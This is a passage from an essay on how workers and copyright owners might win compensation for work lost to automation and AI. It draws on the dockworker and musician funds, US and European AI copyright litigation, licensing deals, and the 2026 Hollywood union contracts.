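The fund covered only the "present fully registered" dockworkers. *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015) follows 743 men who started on the San Francisco docks in 1959 with partial registration. About 60 per cent were young Black men. These men, known as B-men, took the jobs that fully registered men left unfilled and did most of the work in the holds, where the loss of the old rules hurt most. They could not vote on the union's decisions.

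Many expected full registration to follow soon, as it had for their fathers and other relatives, but the union told them in 1961 that it would not. In 1963, 82 of them lost their registration altogether, and many spent the next eighteen years trying to win their jobs back.

Lim's account draws heavily on the men's own testimony and is openly sympathetic to them, but the terms of the agreement support her main point. The agreement paid established workers for giving up rules that had also protected their successors. A man hired in 1959 lost the protection of the same rules and got nothing from the fund.

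### The bargain over containers that came too late

The 1966 renewal raised the employers' payments to $6.9 million a year for five years. A man of 62 or older with 25 years' service could retire with $13,000, and would lose part of it if he put off retiring. The renewal also dropped the wage guarantee. Total hours had risen since 1960, so the guarantee probably seemed an expensive way to insure against a fall in work that wasn't happening.

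Container cargo at the Pacific ports rose from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Hours worked fell by about a fifth between 1969 and 1970. Containers could be packed far from the pier, so warehouse workers in another union, the Teamsters, could do much of the dockworkers' old job.

In July 1971 the ILWU began a strike that closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days, with a break under a court order. The union wanted a full week's work or pay, and control over packing and unpacking containers. It also objected to employers choosing their own permanent crews of skilled men instead of taking whomever the hiring hall sent. *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) sets out the settlement of February 1972, which guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week. This time the guarantee also covered B-men, at 18 hours.

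To help pay for the guarantee, employers would contribute $1 for every long ton (2,240 pounds) of container cargo that anyone outside the ILWU packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained that the charge was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from using their services. In May 1972, three months after the settlement, a federal judge struck down the charge and the clauses that reserved container work near the ports for the ILWU.

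In 1960 the union gave up rules governing its own members' work in exchange for payment, so only the employers it bargained with had to agree. By 1972 it was trying to impose a charge on container packing that other companies' workers were already doing, and those companies went to court. The pay guarantee survived because the shipping lines still needed dockworkers to load the ships. The charge might have been easier to win in 1960, when hardly anyone packed containers inland, although nobody then knew how important containers would become.

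### How the two settlements compare

Both groups had leverage before machines fully replaced them. Record companies could replay old songs for free, but they needed musicians for each new one. Shipping lines needed the union's consent to change the rules, and the union could tie up every port on the coast by refusing. Theatre musicians in 1931 had neither advantage.

Neither group got all its money in advance. The dockworkers came closer, because their employers promised $1.5 million for the trial year and a fixed annual payment after that, while the musicians' money arrived only as records sold. Both groups therefore faced the commitment problem that had helped defeat Napster's offer, and both relied on being able to strike again. The musicians' contracts protected this ability by letting their union suspend its labour agreement with any record company that stopped paying the trust. The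 union could also inspect the companies' books. The dock employers had similar leverage over the dockworkers' union, because they could cut their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal stoppage.

Trustees could not force an employer to keep paying, but they could stop either side from taking money already in the fund. The musicians' first fund depended entirely on Petrillo and did not survive a change in the law. Its independent successor, the Music Performance Trust Fund, outlasted him and appointed a new trustee in 2025 (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2026). On the docks, where the union and employers ran the fund jointly, an arbitrator could settle disagreements about its purposes.

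The most important difference between the two funds was who counted as affected. The musicians' trust would hire almost any instrumentalist, so it gave small sums to a very large number of people, many of whom had lost nothing. The dockworkers limited their fund to men already in full registration and paid them enough to retire on. Neither fund did much for people who had already lost their trade to machines.

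### Bargaining over AI while the work can still stop

Workers who want payment for jobs lost to AI should first ask who would be affected if they stopped working. If an illustrator refuses a commission and the client can generate the picture instead, the client loses nothing, and the illustrator is in the same position as the theatre musicians in 1931. Public sympathy alone won't change that, as the three million coupons supporting the musicians showed.

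Some workers can give up contract rules in exchange for compensation. Suppose an insurance company's contract with its staff requires a person to review every claim, and the company wants AI to settle the simple ones. The staff can ask for job guarantees and a retirement fund in exchange for relaxing that rule, but only until the rule lapses or the company moves the work elsewhere. Actors, writers and dockworkers have recently bargained over AI or automation from similar positions.

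In other trades, a small group of workers whom AI companies still need might win money for a much larger group they don't need. People who record new speech or check a model's answers could refuse to work until developers pay into a fund for displaced workers. As the recording ban showed, this causes strain, because those who refuse lose their own income and will resent a fund that gives them nothing. They should therefore get a share from the start.

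The dock agreement's fixed payment went out of date much faster than the two-cent song royalty of 1909. The employers' annual payment rose by 38 per cent in 1966, when output per hour was 40 per cent above its 1960 level. By 1970, output per hour was 140 per cent above its 1960 level. The musicians' trust instead collected a percentage of record sales, and the sales it applied to grew from $151 million in 1949 to $178 million in 1954, according to Variety (1956). For AI, a percentage of what the employer spends on the system would probably work better than a lump sum. The wage guarantee should stay in place even if the first few years go well.

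Unions would also have to decide whether to include trainees and temporary workers. A promise of no layoffs costs an employer little if it can stop hiring, and it does nothing for a trainee who never gets a job. Established workers have an incentive to give up entry-level jobs in exchange for money they keep for themselves, as the dockworkers largely did. Part of any fund could pay for trainee posts, or go to people who have worked in the trade on temporary contracts. Trainees and temporary workers will rarely take part in the union's negotiations, and they have the least power to stop the work.

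## AI developers and the owners of copyrighted work

Unlike dockworkers, who could close a port, novelists cannot slow an AI developer down by stopping work. The bargaining power of authors, artists, musicians and publishers comes mainly from copyright. In the United States, the strength of that right depends on whether training a model on their works is fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 American suits at the end of August 2026. Owners filed eight more in November, according to Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026).

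### What American judges have decided

Judges weigh four things when they decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made the market effect the most important of these.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025 and disagreed about whether competition from a model's output could make the training unlawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on three authors' books was lawful, and compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought such training would usually be unlawful, because a model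 can flood the market with substitutes for the books it was trained on even if it never repeats a sentence of them. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. Meta won because the authors suing it had offered hardly any evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor, attributes that result to "poor lawyering".

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross had infringed copyright, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*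 (Madigan, 2026) argues from the owners' side that the court's reasoning applies far beyond Ross. But Ross's tool found existing judgments and wrote nothing new, so a judge in a chatbot case could easily find that the ruling does not apply.

The most important pending case, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, combines suits by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to decide fair use without a trial. They finished filing their arguments in November, but he had not yet set a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

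OpenAI's best argument is that a model analyses works to extract patterns, and that copyright has never stopped anyone from learning from a book and then competing with its author. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The owners' best argument is that OpenAI copied whole works for profit to make a competing product when it could have bought licences. A reader who gets the news from a chatbot's summary may never visit the newspaper's site, and a count of word-for-word copies does not measure that loss.

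The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two. It said that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein agrees, publishers of current news would keep a claim that writers of old books would lose.

Nobody can predict the outcome with much confidence. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) counted 52 that had arrived by the deadline, of which 26 supported the owners, 18 supported the developers and 8 supported neither. Federal bodies also disagree. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that using vast numbers of works commercially to produce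 content that competes with them goes beyond established fair use, but in September 2026 the Justice Department urged Stein to find that training is fair use.

The two sides also disagree about the harm. In October Stein struck a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI accused its author of hiding a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request.

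### Europe and Britain

European Union law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable form.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German songwriters' society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs, and the court held that the model contained copies of them, which the exception for text and data mining did not excuse. The ruling helps owners whose works a model has memorised, but models do not memorise most of the works they are trained on.

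The same month, the High Court in London mostly ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in its suit against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim over the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that a model that does not store pictures is not an infringing copy, so importing one did not infringe copyright. Getty obtained permission to appeal. If that reasoning stands, a developer can train a model in a country with lenient copyright law and sell it in a stricter one, so the right to refuse permission for training in one country gives owners there much less bargaining power.

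### Disagreement about the size of the award

The two sides in the player piano dispute disagreed about the odds of winning. In the AI cases, developers and copyright owners can agree on the odds and still be far apart on the size of a settlement, because American law allows an award of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time.

Labels owned by Universal and Sony are suing the music generator Suno over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). A complete loss could cost Suno between $45 million and $9 billion. If both sides give the labels an even chance of winning, but the labels expect damages of $10,000 a recording and Suno expects $1,000, the labels would value their claim at about $300 million and Suno would value it at about $30 million. A settlement would then suit both sides only if their combined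 legal costs reached about $270 million.

The news publishers suing OpenAI allege that it infringed 10.8 million works. If the court counted each one separately and found them all infringed, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion.

### What Anthropic paid for

In the largest settlement so far, reached about two months after Alsup's ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to the owners of more than 482,000 books. Alsup had held that Anthropic was wrong to download millions of books from pirate websites, and he had let the three authors sue on behalf of the other owners. The agreement covers only that piracy and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. According to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement Signals AI Innovation Can Thrive Within Existing Copyright Framework* (2025), the settlement doesn't license future training or settle any claim over what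 Claude writes.

The price therefore reflects the threat of statutory damages, not what a book is worth for training. Damages for these books could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion, and Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book and scanned it would have owed the authors nothing more.

Several conditions for a settlement were in place. The ruling had removed most of the doubt about whether Anthropic was liable, and statutory damages meant that nobody had to prove harm. The class action also covered every owner who did not withdraw by 9 February 2026, so an author who held out gained no leverage over the others.

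A judge gave final approval to the Anthropic settlement on 20 July 2026, and owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The lawyers receive about $101.5 million. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, owners can expect the first payments in the week of 23 November, at about 70 per cent of each award, and the rest after Anthropic's final payment into the fund. For most trade books the default is an equal split between author and publisher, which leaves the author about $1,500. A court-appointed official settles disagreements over the split.

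Critics think Anthropic's settlement with book authors was too lenient. In *Anthropic’s Deal with Book Authors Won’t Be Enough*, the Open Markets Institute points out that the company had pirated seven million books, paid for about half a million of them, and was worth more than 100 times the settlement. Many of the remaining books were duplicates, or their owners had not registered them in time to claim statutory damages.

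### When the output competes with the work

A settlement over past piracy can be large because it doesn't let a rival into the market. A licence to train may let one in, which would leave the copyright owner with the same problem that television broadcasters had in the 1960s.

The dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross is the clearest example. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had sold a cheaper direct replacement for Westlaw, and had obtained the headnotes through another company after Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence. The two firms together would probably have earned less than Thomson Reuters earned alone, so no fee Ross could afford would have covered the loss. Citing the cost of the lawsuit, Ross closed in 2021, more than five years before the appeal court ruled.

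Music generators compete with recorded music in a similar way, yet some labels have signed deals with them. Universal settled with the generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno that November. None of the parties published the price, but the other terms suggest how they agreed on one. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they make, and agreed to launch a subscription service that is trained on licensed music and keeps users' songs on the service. Suno agreed to limit downloads and replace its models with licensed ones. Artists can choose whether to let users imitate their voices and use their names.

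Suppose an AI music generator earns 50 a year and costs the labels 80 when its songs can go onto any streaming service. No fee suits both sides, because the developer would pay at most 50 and the labels would need at least 80. If the songs have to stay inside the generator, the product is worse for users and may earn only 35, but the labels' loss could fall to 15. Any fee between 15 and 35 would then leave both sides better off than no deal.

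The labels did not all accept these terms. Moon (2026) reported in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* that Sony is the only major label that has not signed with Udio, and that it sued the company again in July 2026. Universal and Sony have both refused to sign with Suno. Boisvert (2026) reported in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno was training on licensed music by September, but nine days after that report the two labels filed their second suit. They argue that Suno found an indirect way to train its new models on unlicensed songs, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. If they are right, Suno kept the letter of its promise to Warner while its new models still benefited from unlicensed music. On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the new case until a judge rules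 on fair use in the first one, filed in June 2024.

### Licences for news, books and film

Publishers with something that developers can't easily replace have done better. Few of them disclose their prices, so the figures below come from press reports.

| Owner | Developer | What the deal covers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (2024) | OpenAI | Current and archived journalism | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
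| The New York Times (2025) | Amazon | Articles, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| HarperCollins (2024) | Microsoft | Selected non-fiction books, if the author agrees | $5,000 a book for three years |

The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 before suing them. Its licensing deal with Amazon brings in a little under 1 per cent of its revenue. That looks small given that the technology might replace the newspaper, although the Times remains free to sell the same articles to other companies and to sue.

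Film licences have gone less well. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate gave the video company Runway access to its library to build a model for the studio's own use. A year later, press reports said the library had proved too small to train one. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora. A studio that had counted on years of income from Sora would have lost that income even if OpenAI had kept every promise about money.

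How much of this money reaches the people who made the works depends on contracts they signed long before. HarperCollins gives the author half of the $5,000. The French newspaper Le Monde passes a quarter of its AI income to its journalists, but most staff reporters elsewhere have no right to a share because their employers own what they write. The American Federation of Musicians, the union whose members stopped recording in 1942, sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

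### Why one book is worth so little to a model

A developer can leave out a single book and lose almost nothing, so an author who holds out has little to gain.

Suppose that a model's value to its developer rises by 100 with every tenfold increase in the number of books it trains on. A million books then make it worth 600. Removing one book lowers that value by about 0.00004, which is the most the book's owner can ask for. If the developer paid each of the million owners that much, they would together receive about 43, or 7 per cent of the value their books helped create.

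Owners gain little by joining together unless almost all of them join. If half of the owners refused, the developer would lose 30. If nine in ten refused, it would lose 100, and it would lose the whole 600 only if all of them refused. The figures for any real model are unknown, and its returns may not fall in quite this way, but they very likely do fall when a model can learn the same grammar and facts from many books.

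Some works are worth more because users ask for them specifically, such as a famous character or this morning's election results. AI companies have signed large deals for these works. Users don't ask for most books, pictures and songs this way, so their owners can't expect much from bargaining one at a time, even if courts give them a firm right to refuse. But they can threaten to sue over past copying, for which the statutory award may be thousands of times the value the work adds to the model.

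### Freelancers who agree on a price

Authors and illustrators could bargain together, but in the United States that may be illegal. Competition law treats a price agreed between independent sellers as a conspiracy, almost whatever its purpose. Congress exempted employees who form unions, but a freelance illustrator is legally a small business. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised its low fees.

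US antitrust law lets some independent contractors bargain jointly. In 1968 the Supreme Court allowed the musicians' union to set minimum prices for bandleaders, many of whom counted as independent contractors, because the bandleaders competed with the union's employed members. In 2022 a federal appeals court protected jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race over their pay, reasoning that they were selling their labour. Illustrators who jointly refused new commissions unless clients paid for AI use might have a similar defence. The defence would probably fail if they set a joint price for licensing pictures they had already drawn, which looks more like selling goods.

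Copyright owners have two safer ways to set a joint price. One is a class action, in which a judge approves the price. The other is a collective licence, which can be lawful. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that the blanket licences sold by ASCAP and BMI were not automatically illegal, partly because no songwriter could sell such a product alone and partly because members stayed free to license their songs directly. That freedom also limits what a collective can threaten, since a developer that dislikes its price can approach the members one by one.

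European competition policy is more lenient. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not act against self-employed people who work alone and bargain collectively with a much larger buyer.

### Deals that may shut out smaller rivals

OpenAI and other large developers argue in court that they don't need licences, yet they keep buying them. Lemley and Noti-Victor find this puzzling, because courts increasingly count lost licence fees as harm to the owner if a market for such licences exists or is developing. There was no such market when the first suits began in 2022, and each deal a developer signs weakens its defence by helping to create one.

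Large AI developers may buy licences from copyright owners because the deals hurt smaller rivals more. Suppose a large developer earns 100 a year, but would earn only 70 if a start-up entered its market. The start-up would make 8 a year if it could train for free. If the large developer buys licences for 10 and courts then expect everyone to do the same, the start-up would lose money and stays out. The developer earns 90 instead of 70 and the owners get 10 instead of nothing, but customers lose the benefits of competition.

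Developers also had a head start, because they trained their early models without paying. *Anthropic Settles the Authors’ Class Action on Training Data* (2025), on the patent law blog Patently-O, raises the worry that large upfront payments for training data favour companies with cash. Lemley and Noti-Victor propose, among other things, that courts stop treating private deals as evidence of what the law requires and examine how settlements affect competitors. Lemley represents Stability AI and has represented Meta, both of which would benefit if courts gave licences less weight.

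Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that a precedent can't hurt a start-up that nobody sues. Deposing engineers and hiring experts costs about the same whether the defendant is worth $100 billion or has four employees, but the small company will go bankrupt instead of paying. Owners have mostly sued rich companies. Jing accepts that the risk of a suit could frighten investors, but thinks they will discount it once they see that owners leave small firms alone.

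This reply holds for owners who want money, but it works less well for owners who want a rival gone. Thomson Reuters, for example, sued a start-up and would have gained from closing it even without collecting any money. The precedent is also less secure than Lemley and Noti-Victor need it to be for their argument. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm, but the trial judge in the Ross case did count them, according to Matthew Sag's blog post *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). The theory probably explains part of what the largest developers gain from these deals, but fear of losing in court and a need for fresh news explain the deals well enough without it.

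Jing sees more danger in exclusive licences, which would keep everyone else from training on a collection, whatever the courts decide about fair use. A collective body that issues standard licences could also pursue standard claims cheaply against hundreds of small firms.

### Leaving it to the market, or letting owners opt out

In 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended that the government let the licensing market develop on its own for now. The best argument for this is that nobody knows what training data is worth, and the parties to a contract can change a bad price much sooner than Congress changed the two-cent song royalty. News Corp and Warner have made deals, but they are large sellers whose works are hard to replace. Poets have had no comparable offers and have little reason to expect them, because one book among a million adds little to the training data.

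In December 2024 the British government proposed to follow the EU and let developers train on any lawfully accessible work unless its owner opted out. This would have made clear to developers which works they could use. Only 3 per cent of those who answered the online consultation supported the plan. Owners disliked having to object work by work, and an author can't easily attach an opt-out to copies on other people's websites. Opting out also brings in no money by itself. In a report published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

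### Collective and statutory licences

STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, began offering a collective licence for AI training in September 2025. An extended collective licence also covers owners who never joined the society, unless they opt out. The US Copyright Office suggested considering extended licences if the market fails in a particular field. They would get money to people whom no developer would ever contact, but many creators distrust them. Spain withdrew a draft decree for such licences in early 2025 after artists protested that it would let others sell their work cheaply.

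In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, under which developers could use any work they had lawful access to and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they sold a product, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, and a single body would collect the money for all owners, including non-members. The plan was released for public comment. The technology industry's representative on the committee dissented, preferring a copyright exception that required no payment.

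A strong argument for a scheme like India's is that smaller developers could train on the same works as OpenAI and pay little until they earned money. It also removes the problem of bargaining over a single book, because the owner's share no longer depends on what the developer would lose without that book. The argument against it is that owners who expect AI output to destroy the market for their work could not refuse, and would receive a fee that officials had to guess.

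The payment for each book could also be tiny. If a developer with revenue of $20 billion paid out 2 per cent, or $400 million, an even split among ten million books would give each one $40 before the publisher took a share. Dividing the money by use would pay well-known authors more and leave most with almost nothing, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much one book contributed to an answer.

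### Levies

A levy on AI services would avoid some of these measurements. It need not depend on whether a developer copied a particular work, so developers would still owe it if a court ruled that training is fair use or if they trained their models abroad. The levy could also rise with sales of AI products that compete with human work, whereas a licence fee for copying may be the same whether or not the output displaces anyone.

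The main objection to a general levy on AI is that customers who use it to write code or summarise their own documents would pay for harm they don't cause. A levy limited to music and image generators would be fairer, but general assistants can make pictures too.

Legislators could decide who receives the money regardless of who owns the copyrights. Austrian law has directed half of the levy on blank recording media to social and cultural funds. A similar fund for AI could pay an illustrator who sold the copyright to every picture years ago. The fund's managers would still have to decide who counts as an illustrator, and whether someone who gave up the trade two years earlier qualifies.

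## AI developers and workers with no legal claim

An illustrator who owns her pictures can at least threaten to sue an AI developer, but a call-centre agent whose employer installs an AI system has no legal claim and has usually never dealt with the developer. Any payment to workers like the agent has to come from a union contract, a government or a promise by the developer, and each of these covers only some of the people who lose work.

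### Who is losing work

Call centres employ 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, so AI is a likely but unproven cause. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the agents who leave their jobs find other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. AI can do much of that work too, so some of them may have to change jobs again.

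A loss of that size needn't involve any dismissals. A call centre with 100 agents, 30 of whom leave each year, could shrink by 5 per cent in two months just by not replacing them. The people who lose out are those it would have hired, whom nobody can identify.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no measurable effect of chatbots on the pay or hours of Danish workers, but its data end in 2024, when AI could do much less.

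### The developer is rarely the employer

Suppose an insurer pays ten claims handlers $60,000 a year each and replaces them with software that costs $50,000 a year. The handlers lose $600,000 a year in pay, and the insurer saves $550,000. If its rivals do the same, competition will push insurers to pass much of the saving on to policyholders. The developer receives $50,000, so its whole fee would replace only a twelfth of the lost pay. Most of the gain goes to the insurer and its policyholders, who didn't build the AI.

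How much of the money from automation goes to developers depends on competition between them. A company with the only software that could do the job might charge $400,000 and take most of that money. A levy on developers could therefore compensate displaced workers only if developers can charge enough, and cheap rival models keep prices down.

American labour law requires employers to bargain with the union their staff have chosen, but it puts no such duty on a supplier, such as an AI developer. It also generally forbids unions from pressuring other companies to stop dealing with a supplier. The employer's duty is limited too. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, though it must bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. In 1964 the court had required a company to bargain over replacing its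 maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, which looks more like replacing staff with software. A union could argue for bargaining under either ruling.

Most American employees have no union to bargain for them. About one in ten belongs to a union, and in the private sector the share is about 6 per cent. Employees without a union can refuse to train the system that will replace them, but in most states an employer can dismiss them for refusing.

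### A reform that most people would gain from, and vote down

Even workers who wanted to organise would struggle to tell who should join. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how this kind of uncertainty can block a change that would leave most people better off.

| Group | Voters | Change in yearly income, each |
|---|---|---|
| Already in trades that will gain | 40 | +$2,000 |
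| In exposed trades, will move and gain | 20 | +$2,000 |
| In exposed trades, will lose | 40 | −$2,000 |

The change makes 60 people better off and adds $40,000 in total. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 people in exposed trades know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each expects to lose about $667, so they vote against the change without being irrational or especially cautious, and it fails by 60 votes to 40.

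Uncertainty can also lead people to approve a change that leaves most of them worse off. If 30 of the 100 gain $3,000 each and 70 lose $670 each, most would vote against the change if they knew their own outcome. But if 90 of them start in exposed trades, and 20 of those 90 will be among the winners, each of the 90 expects to gain about $146 and votes in favour. The losers can repeal the change once they know they have lost. When voters reject a change that would have worked, however, nobody finds out, so Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that uncertainty favours the status quo. They pointed to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender.

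Ciccone (2004), in a comment on that article, disputed the general conclusion. People who pay to switch trades after a change have a reason to defend it, even if they would have opposed it had they known the cost. A change can therefore pass because of uncertainty and then survive. He also noted that if all voters face the same odds, they approve exactly those changes whose gains exceed their losses. In the example above, all 100 would expect to gain $400 each and would vote yes.

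Compensation could also win over the 60 who are worried. Suppose each winner pays $1,400 into a fund, which gives each loser $2,100. The winners are still $600 better off, and the losers are $100 better off. But a year later the 60 winners can vote to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik recognized this weakness, which is the same commitment problem that Napster's offer had.

AI differs from trade reform because employers adopt it without a vote, so worried voters can't block it by staying at home. They have to get a law passed instead, and would do best to try while most people still think they might need compensation. Once everyone knows who has lost, the others have less reason to pay for it.

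### What writers and actors won

Hollywood's writers and actors could still halt production. In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118, partly over AI.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to members' rights from the Writers Guild of America, sets out the resulting terms for writers. AI can't count as a writer. If a studio hands a writer an unpublished AI-generated script, it must treat the writer as the first writer and can't pay only the lower rewrite fee. A studio must disclose any AI material it supplies and can't make a writer use AI software. These terms remove much of the saving from using AI for a first draft, but they provide no pay for writers whom no studio hires and don't stop a studio from filming an AI script without a writer.

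Members approved the 2026 contract by 90 per cent to 10, according to WGA (2026), and it runs until 1 May 2030. It now requires companies to tell the union when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including pay for writers, but the company doesn't have to agree to pay them. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted four years instead of the usual three, giving the companies an extra year of labour peace, to get money for the health fund. The companies will contribute a projected $280 million in new money.

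The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won more detailed terms. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), these distinguish between a digital replica, which copies an identifiable actor, and a "synthetic", which looks human but copies no particular person. Producers need the actor's consent for many uses of a replica. A producer that uses a replica it did not make must now pay at least the rate for a day's acting, plus the rerun payments that a live performance would earn. From July 2027, producers will also need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

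Producers have agreed to a principle on synthetic performers that strongly favours human ones. They say they don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with using either a real actor in person or a replica of one. The union must receive notice and a chance to bargain on a fixed schedule, and can take a breach to arbitration. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that he expected the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the filming schedule.

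The arbitrator can award damages above what a human actor would have earned. A cap at that level would have let a producer use synthetics, despite the restriction, whenever it was willing to pay the equivalent of an actor's wage.

Producers also can't use an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Record companies got through the first year of the 1942 recording ban on stockpiled records, and a library of replicas would have been a far better stockpile.

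The terms have gaps. A character with an AI-generated face and a human voice falls outside the definition of a synthetic. "Significant additional value" has no fixed meaning until arbitrators define it, and a statement of producers' intent is weaker than a ban. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some members expected the contract to constrain the studios little, and that the union can't strike over the issue until 2030. RedShark News, in *SAG-AFTRA AI deal*, reported that 91.4 per cent of voters approved the contract on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted for it.

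### Dockworkers, casino staff and AI companies

The International Longshoremen's Association closed ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract raises pay by about 62 per cent over its term and bars fully automated equipment. Ports can bring in semi-automated cranes if they agree staffing levels with the union, including at least one extra worker for each new crane. Dockworkers also keep the proceeds of a charge on container cargo that dates from the early years of container shipping.

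Employers need the union's agreement before they install a machine, so the union doesn't have to prove afterwards that the machine eliminated anyone's job. These rules also protect people who haven't started work yet, by keeping more people on the cranes than the work needs. Shippers and their customers pay for the extra workers. The western dockworkers, by contrast, sold their rules in 1960 to the benefit of men already registered.

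The contracts that the Culinary Union signed with the big Las Vegas casino companies in late 2023 come closest to direct compensation. An employer must pay a worker who loses a job to new technology $2,000 for each year of service, and the union can take a refusal to arbitration. The clause gives the employer a reason to blame layoffs on something other than technology, which leaves the union to prove the cause.

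Unions have made a few agreements with AI developers, but hardly any of them pay for lost work. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, agreed that the company would listen to workers' views on AI and respect their right to organise. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put $23 million into an academy, run with the American Federation of Teachers, that trains teachers to use AI. Smaller companies that needed voice recordings have gone further. Ethovox, a company run by voice actors, agreed with SAG-AFTRA in 2024 to pay the actors who recorded its training data a session fee and then a share of revenue. Other voice actors who lose bookings to the model get none of this money.

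### What Trade Adjustment Assistance did

In 1962, the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a taxpayer-funded program for people who lost their jobs to imports. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or moving work abroad had contributed to the layoffs. Workers who qualified could get training and up to about two and a half years of income support while they trained.

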